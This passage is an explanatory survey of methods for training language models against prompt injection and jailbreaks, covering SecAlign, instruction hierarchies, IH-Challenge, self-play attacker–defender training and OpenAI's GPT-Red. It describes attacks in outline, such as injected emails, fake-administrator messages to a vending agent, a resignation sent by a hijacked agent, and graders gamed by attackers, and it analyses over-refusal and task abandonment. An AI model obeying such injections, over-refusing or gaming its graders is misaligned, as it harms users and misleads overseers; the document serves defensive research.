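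SecAlign reduced the success rate of the strongest search-based attacks from 89% to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 97% to 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. StruQ reduced it to 27% and 45%. Neither model gave worse answers to ordinary questions after SecAlign training. That training included no search-based attacks, so the results are evidence that SecAlign's resistance extends beyond its training data.

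But the main test counted an attack as successful only if the response began with the word the attacker wanted, so a response that answered the user and then obeyed the injection would have counted as resistance.

The SecAlign team later built Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with an improved version of the method, in which untrusted data has its own message type. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, applied the Meta SecAlign recipe to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and some of its responses were mixed. In one example, a user asked for an explanation of biodiversity, and an injection asked for an extra sentence about the seasons. The hardened model explained biodiversity and then added the sentence. Such a response fits neither side of a DPO pair, because it is partly right and partly wrong.

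### Scoring the model's own responses

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO learn from responses prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to the attacked email, a program or judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. He and colleagues give this reward:

$$r = \Phi_{\text{user}} \times (1 - \Phi_{\text{attacker}})$$

Φ_user is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. Φ_attacker is defined the same way for the attacker's task. On clean tasks, the reward is Φ_user. The table gives r for each response to the Deskbird email, alongside a simpler reward that depends only on whether the agent was hijacked.

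| Response | User's task done | Attacker's task done | r | Reward for avoiding hijacking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hijacked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abandoned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the simpler reward, a model could get a perfect score by abandoning every email. Multiplying by Φ_user removes that incentive, but an abandoned task and a hijacking now both score 0, even though they need different corrections. An agent that stops early should have kept going, and a hijacked agent should have ignored an instruction.

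The effect is clearer in the update itself. A common algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same input and converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{s}$$

Here μ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If the model writes each of the four responses once, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct response more likely and every token of the others less likely, including the first sentence of the mixed response, which was a good answer. If all four responses fail, every advantage is zero and the email contributes nothing to training.

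A developer could score the two failures differently, giving −c for a hijacking and 0 for an abandoned task, with 1 for a completed task. Suppose an agent that continues has probability p of being hijacked and otherwise completes the task. Continuing then scores (1 − p) − cp on average, which is positive only if p is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 9, the agent does best by abandoning any task with more than a 10% risk of hijacking. A harsher penalty for hijacking therefore encourages the agent to abandon more tasks.

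In tests by He and colleagues, agents trained with the reward r completed more ordinary tasks than agents trained by imitation, but fewer than before training.

### Scoring each token

*SecOPD* also trains the model on its own responses, but scores them token by token. It uses on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model rates each token. The student is the model being trained, and the teacher is a frozen copy of it from before training. The student is given the email with the injection, while the teacher is given a clean version. The clean version wouldn't be available in real use, but the developer has it in training because they inserted the injection.

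Each token z_t of the student's response gets its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta}(z_t \mid x_{\text{attacked}}, z_{<t})$$

The symbol z_{<t} stands for the tokens the student has already generated. A_t is positive if the teacher gives the next token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it gives a lower one. Training treats A_t as a fixed score and makes tokens with positive scores more likely.

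Suppose the student writes the mixed response. It might give "Yes" a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gives it 0.9, for an advantage of +0.41. When the student starts the second sentence with "Deskbird", it might give that word a probability of 0.5. The teacher's input contains no request for a recommendation, so the teacher might give the word a probability of 0.0001, for an advantage of −8.5. The update makes the answer more likely and the advertisement less likely, even though both are in the same response. The teacher's probabilities also depend on what the student has already written, so once the recommendation has begun, the teacher may give the remaining words high probabilities. The largest penalties should therefore fall on the first words of the recommendation.

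Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with three methods on 19,000 examples built from the same public dataset. The next table compares the results. The prewritten attacks come in six versions, and an attack counts as successful if any version works. PISmith trains a new attacker model against each defended model, and a scenario counts as broken if any of ten attempts succeeds. The last two columns give the ASR and benign utility on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that none of the methods used in training.

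| Training | Prewritten attacks, ASR | PISmith, ASR | AgentDojo, ASR | AgentDojo, benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta SecAlign (DPO) | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

DPO made almost no difference against PISmith, while SecOPD stopped most attacks. The comparison is less fair to reinforcement learning, because its reward on attacked examples depended only on whether a judge thought the response had followed the injection. A model could therefore have earned full reward while abandoning the user's task. That may explain why the reinforcement learning model had the lowest ASR on AgentDojo and also completed the fewest ordinary tasks. A reward that also required completing the user's task might have worked better.

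He and colleagues measured a larger loss of utility for SecOPD itself. Its benign utility on AgentDojo was 84.5%, compared with 93.8% for the undefended model.

SecOPD applies only to indirect injections, and only where the system can label which parts of the input are untrusted. It also trains the model to reason as though the injection didn't exist, so a monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of an attack may miss an attempt.

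*PIPETTE* scores tokens in a different way. He and colleagues leave the injection in the input and evaluate each token twice, after adding one of two notes:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^{\text{ignore}}, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^{\text{follow}}, y_{<j})}$$

Both notes quote the injection, but one tells the model to ignore it and the other tells the model to follow it. The word "Deskbird" is more likely after the second note, so its score is negative. Because the notes share a format, the effect of the format should mostly cancel out. Training adds a capped version of this score to the advantage for the whole response. The model can then learn to recognise an injection and ignore it, which it can't learn from a teacher that is never shown one.

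### Training on an explicit rule

The methods so far use examples to teach the model which text to obey, whereas the instruction hierarchy of Wallace, Xiao and colleagues states a general rule. It ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), training teaches the model to follow a lower-priority instruction if it is compatible with the higher-priority ones and to ignore it if it conflicts. The conflicting examples include requests for the opposite of the original task and for an unrelated task.

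StruQ amounts to a hierarchy with two levels. OpenAI said it had built the larger hierarchy into GPT-4o mini. The SecAlign team found that one simple handwritten injection succeeded against that model 1% of the time, but they couldn't run the gradient-based attacks that had beaten StruQ because they could reach the model only through OpenAI's interface.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule a precise form. Let 𝓑₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let 𝓒ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the highest priority. Then:

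$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At each level, the model keeps the responses that also satisfy the new instruction. If there are none, it ignores that instruction.

This formula resolves conflicts between instructions, so it does not by itself stop an injection that only adds a request, as the Deskbird email does. The user wants to know whether the email is selling something, and the email, which arrives as tool output, contains a request to recommend Deskbird. The assistant can answer the question and make the recommendation in one response, so the formula read literally requires it to do both. To prevent this, either a higher-priority message must forbid following instructions in emails, or the model must understand the user's question as a request for an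 answer and nothing else.

The ranking also depends on labels that developers fix before training. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises this, noting that the existing labels can't distinguish an agent's trusted skill files from those written by outsiders.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) trained models to resist jailbreaks by reasoning over a fixed set of safety policies before responding. According to He and colleagues, this improved resistance to attacks the models had not seen.

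He and colleagues adapted the approach to injections. Their agent first checks whether the latest material contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect the task. It then checks that every planned action serves a goal the user authorised. For the Deskbird email, it should detect the request for a recommendation and find that the user never asked for one. The agent first trains on examples of this reasoning that the undefended model writes when prompted. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making both checks as well as for the outcome r.

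On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, outcome rewards alone cut the success rate of one unseen type of attack from 46.2% to 3.6%, and the agent completed 45.5% of the attacked tasks. Adding the two checks lowered the attack success rate to 2.4% and raised task completion to 56.9%. The gain in completed tasks matters more, because few attacks succeeded even with outcome rewards alone. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) likewise prompts models to reason about how the system's and user's instructions relate, and rewards them only for answers that a program can check.

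### IH-Challenge

OpenAI's IH-Challenge is a dataset for training models to follow the instruction hierarchy through reinforcement learning. Only a program grades the responses, which avoids the exploitable faults of language-model judges. Guo and colleagues also wanted the tasks to be easy apart from the conflict between instructions, so that a model would fail because it handled the conflict badly and not because it couldn't do the task.

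Each task starts as a skeleton with a higher-priority message, a blank for the attack and a short Python program that grades the response. In a version of the Deskbird email, a system message might forbid the assistant from naming any software product, and the program would search the reply for "Deskbird". Because the attacker controls only the lower-priority message, the grading rule stays valid whatever the attacker writes. A language model drafts each skeleton along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers discard skeletons whose program misgrades the samples and review the rest by hand. They leave out jailbreaks because no simple program can decide whether an answer is harmful.

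The dataset has four types of task:

| Type | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Single constraint | Obey one rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret |
| Multiple constraints | Obey two to six such rules at once |
| Input-conditioned | Find something in a message, such as the latest city name, and report it in a strict format |
| Anti-over-refusal | Fulfil a legitimate request that looks forbidden, such as giving out a password that isn't confidential |

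During training, an attacker model without safety restrictions fills in the blank. It tries a message on the current defender, reads the grade and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. Training then uses the final version. The attacker's parameters never change, unlike when attacker and defender are trained together, but its attacks still get harder because it revises them against an improving defender. That brings the method closer to the min-max objective than StruQ or SecAlign, which prepare their attacks in advance. The defender answers each attack several times, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that pass. Ordinary tasks such as writing and tool use serve as retain data, which helps the model keep its other abilities.

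Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini this way. Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On attacks from Tensor Trust, the online bank game, the share rose from 86% to 94% when the secret was in the system message, and from 76% to 91% when it was in the developer message. On a separate test of conflicts between system and developer messages, the share stayed at 86%.

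The model also improved on some tasks that can't be graded with Python. OpenAI tested it on safety-sensitive conversations with a safety policy in the system prompt, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training tasks included no jailbreaks, so this result supports the idea that training on simple conflicts teaches a more general habit. On an internal test of injections against agents, resistance rose from 44% to 100%, but those attacks were static. On a second injection test, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

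The most demanding test used 127 paid attackers who could revise their attacks and shared a bounty if they succeeded. Their success rate per assigned task fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, although they made more attempts on the hardened model, an average of 52 per task compared with 33. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. These attackers worked on the same types of task that the model had trained on, so the result is better evidence of how the model handles new attacks than of how it handles new situations.

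A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing. If the rule is to keep a PIN secret, "I can't help with that" always gets full marks. The anti-over-refusal tasks are meant to prevent this. On legitimate requests like those used in training, the share that the model handled properly rose from 79% to 100%. On similar requests adapted from Tensor Trust, it fell from 91% to 90%. So the model did not become noticeably more likely to refuse, but the improvement did not extend beyond the training tasks. People also liked its ordinary replies somewhat less. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' stylistic preferences from 46% to 40%.

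To see what each type of task contributed, the researchers retrained the model without some of them:

| Tasks in training | Hierarchy respected | Legitimate requests handled | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| All except anti-over-refusal | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Multiple constraints and input-conditioned only | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

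Leaving out the anti-over-refusal tasks made the model slightly more resistant but much less helpful, similar to the effect of removing the benign prompts from WildJailbreak. In the last row, also removing the single-constraint tasks restored most of the lost helpfulness, even though nothing in the remaining data targeted over-refusal. The single-constraint tasks were probably teaching the model to refuse, since a refusal satisfies many of them. A refusal is much less likely to pass when the response must also contain a particular word or report a city in a fixed format.

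## Training the attacker and the defender together

A model soon learns to resist a fixed set of attacks, and then learns little more from training on them. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 attacks until it resists 990 of them every time. GRPO compares responses to the same input, so when an attack never succeeds, every response gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that attack. The model keeps learning from the other ten, but the data doesn't include new attacks that would succeed against it.

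In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a defender on attacks collected in advance, and it soon gave harmless replies to nearly all of them. But 69.5% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak's test set still succeeded against it. They found a similar problem when they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacks grew less varied, and the attacker increasingly turned harmful requests into harmless ones or the reverse, which made winning easier.

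The attacker in IH-Challenge revises its messages against the current defender, but the attacker's parameters stay fixed. In co-training, developers update both models, so the attacker can learn new strategies as the old ones stop working.

### Taking turns

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was an early version of this for large language models. Its attacker and defender both started from Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, with basic training in following instructions. The team wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand and used 1,700 of them for training.

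In each round, the attacker reads prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones. The defender answers them, and two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training examples for the attacker. Answers that score well on both counts become examples for the defender to imitate.

The helpfulness score keeps blunt refusals out of the training data. The defender's refusal to write a tweet calling everyone in San Francisco a drug user scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it didn't go into the training data. Asked what people would say to an accountant to get out of paying tax, the defender replied that this was illegal and suggested questions about legal savings. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, and was included.

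A weakness of this selection is that in most rounds a successful attack gives the defender no example to learn from, because the defender answers each prompt only once. The defender learns from the attack only if the attacker later writes a similar prompt that the defender handles well. In the first round, too few answers passed both thresholds, so Ge and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompts, which produced more.

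After four rounds, unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7% according to a reward model, but by 53.7% according to human reviewers. Reward models had also selected the training data. That probably explains part of the gap, because training favours answers that these models score well, whether or not people agree.

### One model in both roles

Each side in MART trains against an opponent from the previous round. Liu and colleagues removed this delay with Self-RedTeam, a self-play method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Every update uses attacks and replies that the current version has just written.

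Training started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its usual refusals. The model first receives a plain request from WildJailbreak and rewrites it as the attacker. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender. Half of the original requests are harmful and half are harmless. In each role, the model reasons before writing, and that reasoning is hidden from the other role.

A judge model decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender scores points for a harmless answer, for refusing a harmful request and for not refusing a harmless one. The attacker gets the same score with the opposite sign, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also earns a bonus if a harmful request stays harmful after rewriting, or a harmless one stays harmless.

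Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified game. The reward is positive for good answers, negative for harmful ones and zero for a refusal. The defender tries to raise the reward and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender could always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt gave it less than zero, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, then, every possible prompt gets an answer with a reward of at least zero.

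The guarantee covers only what the judge classifies as harmful, and a defender that refuses everything would satisfy it. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

The table compares versions of the model, two of which also trained on ordinary chat examples to preserve conversational quality. The fourth column shows how often the model answered harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, and the last shows how often it followed every formatting instruction in a prompt.

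| Training | WildJailbreak attacks, ASR | "Do Anything Now", ASR | Harmless prompts answered | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 93.7% | 99.2% | 73.8% |
| Fixed attacks, plus chat | 43.2% | 45.2% | 89.4% | 58.4% |
| Self-play, plus chat | 24.0% | 39.6% | 80.6% | 59.2% |
| Self-play without private reasoning or chat | 6.2% | 4.5% | 47.0% | 47.9% |

Self-play made the model more resistant than training against fixed attacks did, but the model also refused more harmless prompts, so some of the gain may come from a general tendency to refuse. In the extreme case in the last row, few attacks succeed, but the model refuses more than half of the harmless prompts. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the safety gains came without substantial loss of general ability. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fall in instruction-following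 from 73.8% to 59.2%.

Sharing one set of parameters also caused the attacker to refuse some of its assignments. Liu and colleagues regard this as a useful safety feature because it makes the finished model harder to misuse as an attacker. The refusals also reduce the number of attacks the defender faces.

### Two models with different aims

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against both sharing parameters and making the game zero-sum. A model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to, they reason, is not a safe defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time:

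$$\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{att}}(c,s,x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\rho(x \mid c,s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c,s)}\Big]$$

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

The attacker ρ takes a request s, whose class c is harmful or harmless, and rewrites it as x. The defender π receives only x and answers with y. R_att and R_def are their rewards. The second term in each line penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, which keeps the attacks readable.

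In a zero-sum game, R_att would equal −R_def. An attacker could then win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to decline. That is too easy, and it teaches the defender little about manipulation. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender treats a request as the wrong kind:

| Original request | What the defender should do | What the attacker wants |
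|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Offer safe information on a related subject | Harmful help |
| Harmless | Help | A reply that withholds help |

The attacker gets no credit for a rewrite that changes the meaning of the request. The attacker also tries to provoke refusals of harmless requests, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

A judge model compares two responses and picks the better one, and the attacker and defender learn from these pairs through DPO. SecAlign prepares its pairs before training, while AdvGame generates new ones as training proceeds.

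With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, AdvGame cut the success rate of PAIR's adaptive attacks from 45.0% to 7.2%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it only to 37.2%. AdvGame did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against a gradient-based search that produces unreadable text, with attack success rates of 25.3% and 23.4% respectively. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately trained only against readable attacks.

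Results were weaker with Llama 3.1 8B. "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks still succeeded 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%. The model answered only 69.9% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%, so rewarding the attacker for provoking refusals did not prevent over-refusal.

### How much the learning attacker contributes

AdvGame changed several things at once, so Paulus and colleagues retrained the Qwen model, leaving out one part of the method each time. The table gives attack success rates. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests, here combined with jailbreaks written in advance.

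| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of recent models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The last row concerns which version of each model generates the attacks and responses. The full method uses a running average of recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes. Removing that average hurt results far more than stopping the attacker from improving. Training the attacker clearly helped, but much of AdvGame's advantage over earlier methods probably comes from the judge and the averaging.

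Paulus and colleagues also found GRPO unstable for this kind of training. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft made it work in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). They update the attacker for ten steps while the defender stays fixed, then swap. The attacker first trains alone against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Otherwise the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding good ones. Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a good attacker. A Llama model without refusals succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 14.1% of one set of harmful requests using single messages, compared with 72.5% for a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen attacker.

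Their method also handles several scores at once. The attacker gets one score for success and another for the quality of its prompt. If training simply added them, the score that varied more would drown out the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues put each score on a common scale first:

$$z_c = \frac{r_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad \hat{A} \propto \sum_c w_c\, z_c$$

Here r_c is the attempt's score of type c, and μ_c and σ_c are the average and standard deviation of that score across attempts at the same goal. The weight w_c sets how much type c counts. Training then rescales the total across the whole batch to get the advantage Â.

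The next table shows both groups' results for a Qwen2.5-7B defender. The groups measured different success rates for the same untrained model, so the rows are comparable only within each group.

| Defender | Measured by | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
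| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Untrained | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| Trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

The same mismatch undermines a claim about over-refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answered 95.6% of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's. But neither method changed the score much from that of the untrained model, which Bullwinkel and colleagues measured at 95.6% and Paulus and colleagues at 82.4%.

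The defender trained against the larger attacker was more resistant, which supports the idea that training against stronger attackers works better. It also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, 88.8% compared with 95.6%.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and defender together, the attacker settled on a few ways of framing requests, and two methods for encouraging more random word choice did not fix this. They suspect that this mode collapse explains why "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which use a different style, still worked fairly often. Liu and colleagues had found more varied attacks in self-play than with a fixed defender, so training the defender too may help but not be enough to prevent mode collapse.

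### The loop behind Atlas

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker on Atlas, its web browser, in which a ChatGPT agent can read pages, click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find indirect injections against this agent.

Before finalizing an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the draft, then tries again. This gives it an advantage over people outside OpenAI, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

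In one example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Earlier automated attackers had mostly produced simpler failures, such as outputting a particular phrase or taking a single unwanted action.

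OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently beat it, and by December 2025 it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. The company explained how this process works but published no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the update helped.

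### What GPT-Red is allowed to do

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, extends this approach from a browser agent to many kinds of task. Wallace and colleagues trained it starting from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as they had used for reinforcement learning on recent GPT-5 models. They believe this is the largest documented safety training run.

For indirect injections, the attacker controls a small part of each task. The tasks, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code, are ones that OpenAI already used to train its models. The attacker can change one tool response, such as a search result, or a few files that the task doesn't depend on. It can't change privileged material, such as the file with a user's standing instructions for an agent. Its goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files.

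The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it may replace. It can query the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes sees everything the defender did after reading the attack, and often the defender's token probabilities as well, which real attackers would rarely get. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by not matching the format of a genuine tool response.

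Wallace and colleagues also built tasks with direct injections, jailbreaks and images. In the image tasks, the attacker uses an image generator and might add a malicious web address to a realistic coffee receipt.

### The training loop

Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The training system picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender model.
2. It picks where the attack will go and what the attacker should achieve, and gives the attacker the information it is allowed.
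3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
4. The system checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. It inserts the attack into the defender's run, and the defender continues from that point.
6. It checks whether the attacker achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its own task, and calculates a reward for each.
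7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The trial runs in the third step matter because attackers do better when they can revise. GPT-Red can also write code to test many variants at once. In one direct injection task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

For indirect injections, the attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal within the rules. To earn its reward, the defender must ignore the injection and complete the user's task, so it has no incentive to stop whenever something looks suspicious. For direct injections, a program usually decides who won, and the attacker's and defender's rewards are often exact opposites.

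In jailbreak tasks, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker is trained to raise the score and the defender to lower it. Two filters stop the attacker from cheating. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content, so that the defender only has to do something like translate it. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

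Wallace and colleagues studied this loop in smaller experiments on IH-Challenge. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist that strategy. The attacker started with simple commands to ignore earlier instructions and later used more elaborate attacks, such as text imitating the defender's own reasoning. Defenders trained this way became more resistant than those trained against fixed attackers, even when the fixed attackers could query the defender and revise their attacks.

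### Why one defender was not enough

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a few strategies. Once a trick worked reliably against the only opponent, training put little pressure on the attacker to find another. Keeping the defender fixed made this narrowing worse, and the resulting attackers did poorly against models they had not faced in training.

Wallace and colleagues therefore used a population of defenders, including OpenAI's most resistant earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. A trick that beats one defender may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it first probes each defender for its weakness.

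To check this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried each attack that succeeded against one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. The evidence that the final GPT-Red uses varied strategies is weaker, because it comes from researchers reading the attacks rather than from a measurement like the one Beutel and colleagues used.

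GPT-Red is a strong attacker. It beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the public injection contest of late 2025, compared with 13% for human contestants, according to a post OpenAI published alongside the paper by Wallace and colleagues. Part of that lead comes from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and it improved considerably once it could test drafts.

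GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

### How OpenAI trained and tested GPT-5.6

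OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that trained alongside it. For the released model, the process looks more like MART's rounds than continuous self-play, with each new GPT model facing an attacker trained against its predecessors.

Some of the tests used attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case.

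These attacks were deliberately hard, and some scoring errors make a perfect result impossible. Even so, the measured attack success rate was at least 11%, and close to 50% on the hardest set. The test also makes the newer model look better than it is, as does any test built from attacks that beat an earlier model.

In another test, GPT-Red made new attacks on each model in the contest scenarios, revising them as it went. Its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. This is the best evidence of the model's resistance to adaptive attacks, but the rate is per attempt, so it can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. The share of scenarios in which at least one attempt beat GPT-5.6 could be well above 4%.

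GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the contest, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. Those attacks are static and were written against earlier models.

The largest improvement was on direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this type of attack, and OpenAI had been training models on the output of such attackers for months. The result shows that training can close a known weakness almost completely, but it is poor evidence of how well models would resist attacks that nobody has found yet.

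OpenAI's post reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over many attacks. On the test that used only imitated reasoning, GPT-5.6 failed 4.1% of the time, about 80 times as often.

### What the tests leave open

All of these evaluations are OpenAI's own, and GPT-Red or related attackers wrote most of the attacks. A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks has an advantage against them that it wouldn't have against attacks from an unrelated source. Of the six tests that compared GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 on direct injections, only Tensor Trust used attacks from outside OpenAI.

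It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI did not publish results for a version trained without the attacks. OpenAI's accounts also differ on when this training began. Earlier attackers were first used with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, but with GPT-5.3 according to the post. GPT-5.1 came before both, so it is still a fair baseline, but results for the models in between are harder to interpret.

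GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues plan to extend it in all three areas. Its rules also limit each indirect attack to one tool response or a few files, so someone who controls both a web page and an email that the agent reads could combine them in ways that GPT-Red did not try in training.

Some of the attacker's successes are not real failures by the defender. In one task, the system message forbade emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program then counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. A defender that trains on them may learn to satisfy a faulty program instead of following the evident meaning of the instruction.

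OpenAI gives the least evidence about the side effects of hardening. Its post and paper both say that it tested for over-refusal, and the post also says that normal capabilities were unaffected. Neither the post nor the paper, including its appendices, gives figures for over-refusal or general capabilities, so readers can't check whether GPT-5.6 became more likely to reject legitimate instructions that resemble injections.

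Neither document reports a replication by an outside group. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so others can't repeat the tests with the same attacker, but they can test the general approach on models they have access to. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender against indirect injections, both starting from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The attacker first imitates 3,995 successful attack conversations that two other models produced, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker a head start. In *CoDeL* (2026), a tree search combines and alters earlier attacks while the defender trains on attacked and clean runs.

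## Training against perturbations inside the network

The attackers described so far write text, and finding text that works is slow. A language model first converts its input to numbers, and a developer with access to the model can quickly calculate which small change to those numbers makes a harmful reply more likely. The changed numbers usually don't match any real words, so nobody could type the attack. But differently worded jailbreaks may all shift the model's internal numbers in similar directions, so a model trained to withstand that shift might resist many of these jailbreaks.

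### R2D2 and the cost of optimised text

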